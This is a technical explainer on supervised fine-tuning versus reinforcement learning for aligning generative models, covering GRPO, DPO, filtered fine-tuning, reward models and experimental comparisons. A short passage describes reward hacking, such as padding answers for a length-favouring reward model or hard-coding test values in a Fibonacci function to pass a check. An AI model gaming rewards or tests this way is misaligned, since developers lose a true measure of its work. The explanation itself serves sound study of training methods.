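# Supervised fine-tuning versus reinforcement learning for aligning generative models: when each helps and when it fails

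## What each method trains a model to do

A generative model produces text, images, music or other content after training on a large collection of examples. Developers usually train one in stages. The first and longest is pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from a huge body of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. This example comes from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages.

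Those later stages, together called post-training, bring the model's outputs closer to what people want, such as useful answers, correct reasoning, images that match their descriptions, and refusals when appropriate. The two main methods are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce chosen outputs, and reinforcement learning (RL), which scores the model's own outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

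SFT usually comes first, since RL needs a model that already gives usable answers some of the time. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) established this order. By Lambert's account, it used roughly 10,000 example answers for SFT, 33,000 prompts for training a model of human preferences, and 31,000 prompts for RL against that model. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million SFT examples and a million pairs of better and worse answers, then applied RL on only about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek alternated the two methods for its reasoning model R1 (2025), using SFT, a long RL run, SFT again on about 800,000 samples, and a final round of RL. R1's RL training took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. Developers have since raised the share of compute they use for RL, and several 2026 recipes train separate specialist models with SFT and RL before merging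 their skills into one model.

### The two losses

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both adjust the probability π(y|x) that a model gives each possible output y for a prompt x. RL researchers call this distribution the policy. A language model writes y one token at a time, so π(y|x) is the product of the token probabilities, and log π(y|x) is the sum of their logarithms. For an image or music model, y is a picture or a recording. Models that do not generate token by token need a substitute for this sum.

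SFT starts from a dataset D of prompts paired with outputs that someone considers worth copying. Training reduces this loss:

SFT loss = E[−log π(y|x)], with (x, y) drawn from D

E stands for the average. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while a token at 0.001 adds about 6.9, so training adjusts the model most strongly for tokens it gives a low probability. Developers normally leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to write answers rather than predict questions.

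RL starts from a reward r(x, y), a number that rates an output. The aim is to raise the average reward of the outputs that the model itself samples. The difficulty is that the model's parameters determine which outputs appear in that average. The usual way round it is the identity ∇π = π · ∇log π, where ∇ is the gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises a quantity fastest. Summing over all possible outputs gives

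∇E[r] = Σ r · ∇π = Σ π · r · ∇log π = E[r · ∇log π(y|x)], with y sampled from π

A developer can therefore sample some outputs and push up the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. This estimate is noisy. Subtracting a baseline, any quantity that does not depend on the particular output, leaves the average gradient unchanged and reduces the noise. What remains after the subtraction is the advantage A(x, y), a measure of how much better an output did than the model's usual attempt at the same prompt. The policy-gradient loss is then

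RL loss = E[−A(x, y) · log π(y|x)], with x drawn from the prompts and y sampled from π

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares the two losses in this form. If A is always 1 and y comes from a dataset, the RL loss becomes the SFT loss. In RL, y comes from the model, and A is negative for outputs that did worse than the baseline, so training lowers their probability.

On-policy data is sampled from the current version of the model being trained. All other data is off-policy, including answers from people, other models, or older versions of the same model. Ordinary SFT uses off-policy data. RL algorithms are derived for on-policy data, but in practice most use samples from a slightly older version of the model, because developers take several training steps on each batch or run sampling and training in parallel.

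### One step of GRPO

The algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs less compute because it takes the baseline from other answers to the same prompt. One step runs as follows.

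1. The model samples a group of G complete outputs, or rollouts, for one prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64.
2. A reward function scores each rollout.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage, and every token in the rollout receives the same one.
4. The optimizer raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones, within limits.

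Suppose that G is 4 and that one rollout is correct, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, and the deviations from it are 0.75 once and −0.25 three times. The standard deviation is √(0.75/4), or 0.433. Dividing gives an advantage of 1.73 for the correct rollout and −0.58 for each of the three wrong ones. (Software that computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of G gives 1.5 and −0.5.) The same arithmetic covers every other result that a group of four can have:

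| Correct rollouts out of 4 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none |

The rarer result in a group always gets the larger weight. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) treats this as a flaw of the estimator, since a single odd rollout can account for a disproportionate part of the update. The variant Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, which leaves 0.75 and −0.25 in the example. Lambert points out that this has a drawback too, because the variant gives less weight to a hard problem that only one attempt solves, and the model may have the most to learn from that problem.

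The limits in step 4 come from clipping. For each token, the algorithm divides the token's probability under the updated model by its probability when the model sampled it. With a clipping range of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once this ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops once the ratio falls below 0.8. When the samples come from the current model, the ratio starts at 1, so clipping has no effect until the second step on the same batch. *DeepSeekMath* took one step per batch, while *DAPO* (2025), a later modification of GRPO, took 16.

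GRPO can also include a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before RL. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(P‖Q) = E[log P(y) − log Q(y)], with y sampled from P

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. If P splits its probability evenly between two outputs and Q splits it 90 to 10, KL(P‖Q) is about 0.51 and KL(Q‖P) is about 0.37. The RL penalty is β · KL(π‖π₀), where π is the model being trained, π₀ is the reference model and β sets the penalty's strength. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04. Many later reasoning models, including Magistral and Open-Reasoner-Zero, were trained without this penalty. Lambert links its removal to longer training runs and to rewards that are harder to exploit.

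### When the reward gives no signal

The first and last rows of the table show the method's main weakness. If all four rollouts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the reward does not change the model. Only a KL penalty, if there is one, still has an effect.

If a model solves a problem with probability p, all G rollouts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G and all succeed with probability p^G, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) shows in a short proof. At p = 1% and G = 8, about 92% of groups contain no correct answer. With 64 rollouts per group, more than half still contain none.

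These groups are common in practice. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, *Selective Rollout* (2026) found that about 40% of the training batch had zero advantage, and that stopping unpromising groups early cut this share to about 28%. When the loss averages over the whole batch, these groups also dilute the signal from the others, so a batch in which half the rollouts carry no signal yields half the gradient. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86, across training checkpoints, between the share of problems with no correct rollout and the model's relative performance. A weaker model fails more problems whatever the cause of its weakness, so this correlation alone cannot show that the missing signal held the model back.

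One remedy is to filter the prompts. Many developers do this before training, keeping only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. *DAPO* filters during training, sampling until the batch contains only prompts with mixed results, and it reached the same performance faster that way. Neither approach helps with a problem the model never solves. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) describes two measures for that case. The first replaces one failed rollout with a verified correct solution. Because this success comes from outside the current group, the method moves some way towards SFT. The second replaces the group mean with a fixed baseline of 0.1, so that every failure gets a negative advantage. This makes the sampled errors less likely but doesn't show the model what a right answer looks like.

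SFT avoids this problem because its loss gives a signal at every token of every example, even when the model would almost never have written that example. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the contrast exact by rewriting SFT as a kind of RL. In this version, the model samples outputs and receives a reward only when one matches the dataset's answer word for word. The reward is 1/π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to that answer. An answer with a probability of one in a million appears, on average, once in a million samples and then receives a reward of a million. The two factors cancel, so the answer gets the same average weight in training however unlikely it was.

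The cancellation explains why SFT can teach a format, a fact or a way of solving problems that the base model lacks. It also means that SFT trains the model to reproduce everything in the example, including mistakes and accidents of style, and that the training signal is strongest where the example differs most from what the model would usually generate. RL gives one number for a whole rollout, so every token in a 500-token answer with one bad step gets the same advantage, whereas SFT on that answer would supply a separate target for each token.

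### Where the reward comes from

For qualities such as clarity or tact no formula exists, so developers train a reward model. People, or another AI system, compare two answers to the same prompt and choose one. The reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number, then learns scores that fit these choices under the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

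Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. If they are equal, the judge is equally likely to choose either answer. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance of being chosen, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the score of the answer the judge chose. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing. RL with such a reward is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

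A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check of the model's output. For a mathematics problem, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. For code, it runs tests, and for an image, it might count the objects. The reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, although some set-ups give partial credit.

Reward models and programmed checks are both proxies for what the developer wants, and RL raises the reward even when that doesn't serve the developer's goal. Raising the reward without achieving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. For example, a reward model that favours longer answers will teach a model to pad its answers. A check can also reward a wrong solution. Lambert illustrates verifiable rewards with a Fibonacci function that must return the right values for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. A function that only stored those three values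 would earn the full reward. SFT has no reward to exploit during training, but if its examples were selected with a flawed score, the model can learn the flaw.

### Preference training without RL

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses the same comparisons as a reward model but needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training. It rests on a fact about RL with a KL penalty. The policy that maximizes E[r] − β · KL(π‖π₀) has a known form:

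π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is the reference model with probability shifted towards high-reward outputs. If one output's reward is 1 higher than another's, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by e², about 7.4, when β is 0.5, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

Solving this equation for r expresses the reward through the policy itself. In the Bradley-Terry formula only the difference of two rewards appears, so the unknown Z(x) cancels, and what is left is a loss on pairs:

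DPO loss = E[−log σ(β · (log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))))]

Here y⁺ is the preferred output and y⁻ the rejected one. Training widens the gap between their log-probabilities relative to the reference model. Since the loss depends only on this gap, both log-probabilities can fall, as long as that of the rejected output falls further. Lambert suggests this may be why online methods tend to perform slightly better. DPO is normally off-policy because it trains on a fixed set of pairs, but some versions sample new pairs from the current model during training.

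The formula for π* also lets us describe both SFT and RL as minimizing a KL divergence. Minimizing the SFT loss is the same as minimizing KL(data‖π), an average over the dataset's outputs, so the loss is high when the model gives too little probability to any kind of example in the dataset. Maximizing reward with a KL penalty is the same as minimizing KL(π‖π*), an average over the model's own outputs, so an output that the model never samples has almost no influence. This second equivalence requires the KL penalty, because RL without it has no such fixed target.

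### What each method needs, and what a fair comparison separates

SFT needs good example outputs, which people can write or a stronger model can generate. Soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, about 10,000 human-written answers were enough for the best results among open models. Large synthetic sets now work better on most tasks, and Lambert estimates that around a million prompts prepare a general model well for later stages of training. SFT usually passes over the data once or twice, with the same machinery as pretraining.

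RL needs prompts, a reward that can score anything the model might write, a model that succeeds at least occasionally, and a lot of sampling, but it doesn't need example outputs. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions, so a single pass with 64 rollouts per question would generate about 9.2 million answers. RL with verifiable rewards may return to the same problems hundreds or thousands of times. RL also uses more memory than supervised fine-tuning, since the system may have to hold a reference model and a reward model alongside the one being trained.

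Because of these differences, an experiment that pits ordinary SFT against GRPO changes several things at once. The outputs come from a different source, and one method learns from bad outputs while the other never sees any. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these two factors with four training objectives:

| | Fixed outputs from elsewhere | The model's own samples |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs only | SFT | 1–0 Reinforce |
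| Good and bad outputs | SimPO | GRPO |

SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't use a reference model. 1–0 Reinforce weights correct samples 1 and incorrect ones 0, which amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers. A difference between the columns suggests that the source of the outputs matters, and a difference between the rows suggests that the use of bad outputs matters.

Differences in data and compute can also distort a comparison of SFT and RL. SFT may have had more information per problem, because a worked solution from a stronger model contains reasoning that a final answer alone does not, while RL may have had sixty times as many outputs to learn from. Settings such as the learning rate also matter. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs each could reach, because a difference between single runs might only have reflected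 a better choice of learning rate for one of them.

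## What separates the two methods once examples are chosen by reward

A developer who has a reward can use it without running RL by sampling many outputs from the model, scoring them, discarding the failures and running ordinary SFT on the rest. This is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning or filtered fine-tuning. It works with any model that generates samples. With an image model, for example, the filter might keep only pictures with the right number of objects. An older, related method, reward-weighted regression, handles graded rewards by keeping every output in the dataset and weighting its log-probability in proportion to its reward. Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton published an early form in 1997, and Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal applied the method to robot control ten years later.

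*Agent Q* (2024), a paper on autonomous agents, describes filtered fine-tuning as simple and relatively successful, but reports that it tends to perform worse than standard RL in text generation, particularly in reasoning. Although both methods train the model on its own outputs and use a reward to determine which ones to reinforce, a short derivation shows how they still differ.

### Filtered fine-tuning as a lower bound on reward

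Let μ(y|x) be the probability that the sampling model gave an output, and π(y|x) the probability under the model in training. RL tries to raise the average reward of outputs from π, but the dataset holds outputs from μ. Multiplying and dividing by μ gives

E[r], with y sampled from π = E[w · r], with y sampled from μ and w = π(y|x)/μ(y|x)

The ratio w is the importance weight, so an output that has become twice as likely since sampling counts twice. The identity is exact as long as μ gives nonzero probability to every output π can produce.

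For any positive number w,

w ≥ 1 + log w

and the two sides are equal only at w = 1. If the reward is never negative, multiplying both sides by r keeps the inequality, so

E[r], with y sampled from π ≥ E[r · log π(y|x)] + constant, with y sampled from μ

The constant contains the terms that depend only on r and μ, which training does not change. If r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the failures drop out. The part that training can change is then the negative of the SFT loss on the successes, multiplied by the sampling model's success rate. Lowering that SFT loss therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) derives the result in this form from a bound already known in the RL literature.

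To see how close the lower bound is to the true success rate, suppose that 25% of the original samples succeed and that training multiplies the probability of every success by the same factor w. The true success rate is then 0.25 · w, and the lower bound, including its constant, is 0.25 · (1 + log w).

| Growth in the probability of each success | True success rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no training yet) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
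| 2 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 3.6 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Before training, the bound equals the true value. It loosens as the trained model moves away from the model that produced the samples, and in this example it cannot exceed 0.60.

The gradients also match at first and then diverge. At the start, when π and μ are the same, the gradient of the bound is the average of r · ∇log π over the model's own samples, which is the policy gradient without a baseline. The first step of SFT on freshly filtered samples is therefore, on average, a step of RL. As RL continues, a success that has become more likely appears more often among the new samples and gets more reinforcement, while in a fixed dataset it keeps its original frequency. SFT thus trains the model to reproduce the mix of successes in the data, whereas RL without a KL penalty can settle on any mix that earns the reward.

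Qin and Springenberg use a game with two levers to show the drawback of fine-tuning only on successes. The right lever always pays 1, and the left lever pays 1 half the time and otherwise nothing. A player who chooses at random earns 0.75 on average. Two thirds of this player's winning pulls are on the right, so a model fine-tuned on them pulls right two thirds of the time and earns about 0.83. The best policy, always pulling right, earns 1. The losing pulls, all on the left, were the clearest evidence against that lever, but the filter removed them. A mathematics model is in a similar position when it can choose between a reliable approach and one that works half the time, if fine-tuning cannot make the weaker approach more reliable.

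### Fresh samples and failed ones

Sampling again from the fine-tuned model gradually fixes the problem. In the lever game, each round of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning doubles the odds of a right pull, from 1:1 to 2:1, 4:1 and 8:1, and the expected reward rises from 0.75 to 0.83, 0.90 and 0.94. In the derivation, the current model replaces μ, so w returns to 1 and the bound again equals the true reward at that model. Qin and Springenberg interpret the ReST methods, which repeat this cycle on language models, as repeatedly optimizing the bound. If every step uses a new batch, the procedure becomes 1–0 Reinforce, a form of on-policy RL that gives failures zero weight, which Shenfeld and colleagues used in their comparison.

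Qin and Springenberg also tighten the bound without new samples. Their importance-weighted SFT multiplies each retained example by q/μ, where q is a slightly older copy of the model in training. The bound approaches the true reward as q approaches π. In the lever game, this recovers the best policy from the original pulls, because the weight on right pulls grows as the model gives them more probability. A few examples can acquire very large weights and dominate the update, so in practice the weights need clipping or smoothing.

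Qin and Springenberg tested the method on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with 1,000 curated reasoning traces. It scored 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, against 56.7% for plain SFT on the same traces. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 64.1% against 60.6%. AIME has only 30 problems, so the ten-point difference is three problems. The experiment also departs from the derivation. Another company's model wrote the traces and its probabilities were not available, so they used the starting model's probabilities in place of μ.

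The two things RL adds to filtered fine-tuning are fresh samples and negative weights. The derivation fails for negative weights because multiplying w ≥ 1 + log w by a negative reward reverses the inequality. For a penalized output, the log-probability term is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and raising it doesn't guarantee that the true value rises. The bound can also rise without limit. If a failure with reward −1 makes up 1% of the samples, eliminating it would improve the true average reward by 0.01, but the logarithmic objective improves by 0.046 with every hundredfold cut in the failure's probability. An optimizer can therefore keep suppressing an output that is already very rare, and damage the rest of the model in the process.

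Dropping the failures avoids this. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes SFT on rewarded outputs as a way to prevent catastrophic failure from negative examples. However, the objective keeps the model near the distribution that produced the data, which limits how far it can improve before the developer has to sample again. Adding a constant to make every reward positive would restore the bound, but it would also train the model to imitate its failures. If rewards of −1 and 1 become 1 and 3, failures get a third of the weight of successes.

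GRPO can still use negative advantages because its samples come from a recent version of the model, and clipping limits how far it pushes down a sample's probability when it takes several steps on one batch.

### Reading SFT as RL with a distorted reward

The comparison also works in reverse, with SFT rewritten as RL. In Jiang and colleagues' version, the model earns a reward of 1/π(y|x) whenever it reproduces the dataset's answer. This reward is largest for the answers to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Generalization of SFT* that it makes updates unstable and causes overfitting on a few improbable examples. SFT never computes this reward, but it gives an unlikely answer far more influence than RL would with a reward of 1 for the same answer.

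Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies the loss by the probability that caused the distortion:

DFT loss = E[−Σ p · log p], summed over the tokens of each example

p is the model's current probability for the example's next token, and the optimizer treats the factor in front of the logarithm as a constant when it computes the gradient. A token with probability 0.9 keeps 90% of its weight in training, while one with probability 0.001 keeps 0.1%. The change takes one line of code. In the derivation, the factor is the probability of the whole answer, but that number is so small that the model learned nothing when Wu and colleagues tried it. Average accuracy was 15.75%, compared with 15.92% before training and 31.58% with the token-level version.

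They trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each problem. Four of the models gave these results, in percent:

| Model | Before training | After SFT | After DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

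SFT sometimes lowered scores on harder problems. On OlympiadBench, the 1.5B model's score fell from 15.88% to 12.63% with SFT, while DFT raised it to 27.08%. On the HumanEval programming test, DFT raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score from 62.2% to 67.7%, while SFT lowered it to 54.9%. DFT's advantage over SFT was smaller on visual mathematics problems, about two points on the MathVerse benchmark.

Wu and colleagues compared filtered fine-tuning with online methods. They sampled four answers to each of 100,000 questions from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and kept the roughly 140,000 correct ones. Plain SFT on these answers averaged 23.97%, and DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers averaged 23.20%. The online methods did better, with 28.66% for PPO and 32.00% for GRPO. Plain SFT was eight points behind GRPO, but DFT, which reweights the loss on the same fixed set of correct answers, reached 35.43%.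 This does not show that DFT is better in general, because the comparison covers one small model and the GRPO run used only four rollouts per prompt, where *DeepSeekMath* used 64.

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* treats DFT as reward-weighted regression with a particular choice of the auxiliary distribution q, and proves that this gives a tighter lower bound on the RL objective than SFT does. It also finds DFT unstable on some tasks. Both DFT and importance-weighted SFT shift weight towards examples to which the current model already assigns high probability, which is a poor idea when the aim is to teach something new. For example, on Natural Questions, a set of factual queries that people typed into a search engine, Wu and colleagues found that SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%.

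*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) explains the failure by comparing the probabilities that the two losses pull a token towards. SFT's target is always 1. If the model currently gives the token probability p, DFT's target is p + (1 − p) · p, because the method puts weight p on the example's token and the remaining 1 − p on the model's existing distribution. A token at 0.5 has a target of 0.75, but a token at 0.001 has a target of about 0.002, so the example hardly corrects the model. DFT cannot distinguish an odd or badly phrased example, which it is sensible to ignore, from one that supplies knowledge the model lacks, because both can have a low probability.

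### Less room for RL afterwards

The fine-tuning method that produces the better model does not always produce the better starting point for RL. In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with either SFT or DFT, then applied the same RL recipe, DAPO, to both models. The SFT model averaged 23.22% on mathematics before RL and 42.67% after, a gain of 19.5 points. The DFT model started at 36.36% but gained only 3.28 points, finishing at 39.63%. After RL, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts (pass@16) was 70.24% for the SFT model and 59.40% for the DFT model.

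Which method finishes ahead after RL depends on the model. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DFT still finished ahead, by 35.22% to 32.22%, although RL again added much less to it. *Compatibility-Aware Dynamic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on the same model, which reached 33.57% when GRPO followed DFT and 31.54% when it followed SFT. RL added less after DFT than after SFT in all three of these comparisons, but the pattern did not hold outside text-based mathematics. In the same paper, GRPO added 9.5 points to a 3B coding model after DFT and 7.6 after SFT, and it also added more after DFT on visual mathematics problems.

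Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain in mathematics to a feedback loop. DFT takes its weights from the model being trained, so a token that starts out likely gets a large weight, which makes it more likely and increases its weight further. When they grouped tokens by initial probability, the most likely groups moved towards a probability of 1 and the least likely towards 0. The model then produces much the same solution each time, which leaves RL with little to choose between. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DFT raised average accuracy from 20.95% to 35.89%, while pass@16 fell from 64.12% to 53.86%. However, pass@16 is an imperfect predictor of how much RL can still improve a model. On Qwen3-8B-Base, it was slightly higher after DFT than after SFT, yet RL improved the SFT model far more.

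Taking the weights from a frozen copy of the original model breaks the loop. With that one change, Qwen3-8B-Base began RL at 36.65%, about level with DFT, and finished at 46.23%. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes another SFT variant that keeps the model's output more varied. Under RL, models trained with it improved slowly at first but eventually passed those that started from ordinary SFT.

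### A reward model that adds no information

In the mathematics experiments, a program could check any answer the model wrote, so each new sample brought new information. In RLHF, the reward model learns from a fixed set of human comparisons, and all its later scores derive from them. Sampling from the model adds no human judgments, and by the data processing inequality, passing data through an intermediate step can lose information but never create it. Online RL with a reward model nevertheless often gives better results than training the model directly on the comparisons, as DPO does. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) seeks to explain why.

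They first proved that, under ideal conditions, training a reward model and then running RL gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the comparisons. Suppose the reward model can only produce scores of the form r(y) = log π′(y|x), where π′ belongs to the same class of policies as the one being trained. Fitting these scores to the comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model means choosing the π′ that makes the human choices most probable. If RL then maximizes this reward, with a bonus for spreading probability over many outputs in place of the KL penalty, the best policy is proportional to exp(r), as in the formula behind DPO. Since exp(log π′) is π′, RL returns the policy that direct fitting would have found.

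By the same argument, RLHF with a KL penalty to a reference model is equivalent to DPO, provided that the model can represent the best policy. Swamy and colleagues prove a related result connecting SFT to SPIN, a method that uses the dataset's answers as preferred outputs and the model's own samples as rejected ones. In SPIN's linear form, the term from the model's own samples averages to zero, so the samples add no extra feedback and the method reduces to SFT. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also places SFT and DPO in a single framework, built on a reward implicit in the policy.

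The proofs assume perfect optimization and a reward model that can express exactly the same functions as the policy. To see what happens without these assumptions, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia language models to summarize posts in the TL;DR dataset, keeping the offline and online arms as similar as they could. Both arms used DPO with identical settings and started from the same SFT model. The offline arm trained on the human comparisons. For the online arm, they trained a reward model on those same comparisons, starting from the same SFT model with one added layer. They then sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with the reward model, and used the best and worst as a new training pair. GPT-4o judged the results.

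Starting from the SFT model, the online arm reached a win rate 10 to 12 points above that of offline DPO, and the gap stayed roughly constant when both arms had only a fraction of the comparisons. Both arms took the same number of training steps, so extra training does not explain the gap. An online round also improved a model that had already been through offline DPO, with no new human data. Swamy and colleagues use "online" here to mean a round of DPO on the model's own samples, so the result concerns the value of a reward model and self-generated data and does not test PPO or GRPO.

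### The explanations they tested

Swamy and colleagues object to the common view that feedback on the model's own outputs (on-policy data) is inherently more useful than feedback on other text. They argue that the labels come from a reward model trained on the old data, and that the common view does not explain how the model could learn more from those labels than from the data itself. Their objection concerns summary quality, and on-policy data has a separate effect on how much a model forgets.

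Regularization is another possible explanation for the gap, but it doesn't seem to account for all of it. DPO on a fixed dataset cannot hold the model as close to its reference as a KL penalty computed on fresh samples can. Earlier studies added such a penalty to DPO without fully closing the gap, however, and both arms of the summarization experiment used the same regularizer.

Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the online training set by adding prompts from the SFT data, and the win rate barely changed. This is evidence against the idea that additional samples, even redundant ones, make a good solution easier to find, as extra digits make a Sudoku puzzle easier even though the original ones already determine the answer. If they did, adding more samples should help more.

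An online round still improved on offline DPO when the dataset was narrow, so the breadth of the data did not account for the difference. The human comparisons covered summaries from many models, and a reward model might make better use of such variety than a policy can. The narrow dataset removed that variety by using samples from the SFT model alone, with GPT-4o choosing the winners.

The most informative test measured how accurately reward models predict human choices. Any policy can serve as a reward model if we treat its summed log-probabilities as scores. Swamy and colleagues compared such token-by-token scorers with an ordinary reward model, which reads the whole summary and outputs a single number. The ordinary reward model predicted held-out human choices best, followed by the token-by-token scorer and then the version with DPO's reference model. The order was the same when they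 used each scorer to pick the best of many new summaries. A more accurate reward model would help explain a better policy, but the difference in accuracy still needed explaining, because all three scorers had started from the same model and learned from the same comparisons.

### Judging as the simpler task

Swamy and colleagues propose that a good judge is simpler than a good writer and takes less data to learn. Checking a path through a maze only requires seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. They call this difference a generation-verification gap, and computer scientists suspect that many problems have one.

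The mathematics of token-by-token generation shows where the extra difficulty comes from. For the best policy under a reward r, with the same bonus for spread-out probability, the score of a possible next token is

Q(prefix, token) = log Σ exp(r(y)), summed over every complete output y that begins with this prefix and token

A reward model only has to learn r(y), the reward for a finished output. A policy's probability for each token has to reflect the rewards of every way the text might continue. DPO's loss contains no explicit sum over continuations, but it fits the token probabilities directly, so DPO still has to learn this harder function from the comparisons alone. RLHF learns the simpler r from the data, then uses computation to derive a policy from it. This in effect restricts it to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that, if the RL step loses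 nothing, RLHF gives the same result as fitting the comparisons directly under that restriction, but they know of no practical way to impose the restriction except by training a reward model and then running RL.

This is compatible with the data processing inequality, which limits how much information the comparisons contain. A learner with limited data may still extract more of that information with one method than with another. It also fits the equivalence proof, which assumed that the reward model and the policy were drawn from the same set of functions. Neural networks tend to find simple functions first when possible, so two networks of equal size may in effect search sets of very different complexity.

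Some direct evidence suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of many summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one was not visibly better.

### Where RL should have no advantage

If this explanation is right, online training should stop helping when judging and generating are equally hard. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. In one, they shortened the task to two-word summaries, less than a tenth of the usual length, which leaves almost no sequence of decisions to plan. They used GPT-4o for the comparisons because no human ones existed. A round of online training after offline DPO improved the win rate by only about one point.

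In the other case, they made judging harder by replacing the human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that roughly counts how many words of a human-written reference summary appear, in order, in the model's version. Judging by this standard requires knowing the reference summary for each post, and anyone who knows it can write it down. Online training brought no improvement over offline DPO. A second pass of offline DPO still raised the score slightly, so the models had room to improve.

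Both results match the prediction, but each has another possible cause. Two-word summaries leave little room for one method to outperform another, whatever the reason. With ROUGE-L, a reward model that never sees the reference summary for a new post may be inaccurate, and most theories would predict poor results from RL on an inaccurate reward. The experiments did not directly measure the complexity of a judge or a writer. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

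The explanation also implies that online training's advantage should disappear with enough comparisons, since unlimited data would determine the right token at every step without a reward model. In the summarization data, however, the gap was about as wide on the full dataset as on small parts of it. Swamy and colleagues infer that the dataset was far too small for the advantage to disappear. They expect online training to have the largest advantage on long conversations and agent tasks, where a policy must plan many steps ahead and a judge can often look at the result.

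## Which method produces text that people prefer

For open-ended text, researchers usually compare models by win rate, the share of paired comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's output. Models trained with RLHF usually beat SFT models. In most of these experiments, however, the RL model had further training and human judgments that the SFT model did not, so the win rate alone does not show how much RL contributed.

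### How to read a win rate

To measure a win rate, researchers give two models the same prompts, hide which model wrote which answer, and ask a person or an AI system to choose. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, did this for a 7B reasoning model before and after RL, with 150 prompts for writing and other open-ended tasks. Three non-expert annotators and four AI judges marked each pair as a win, a tie or a loss for the RL version. The majority verdicts were:

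| Judges | Wins for RL | Ties | Losses for RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 76 (50.7%) | 61 (40.7%) | 13 (8.7%) |
| AI systems | 95 (63.3%) | 35 (23.3%) | 20 (13.3%) |

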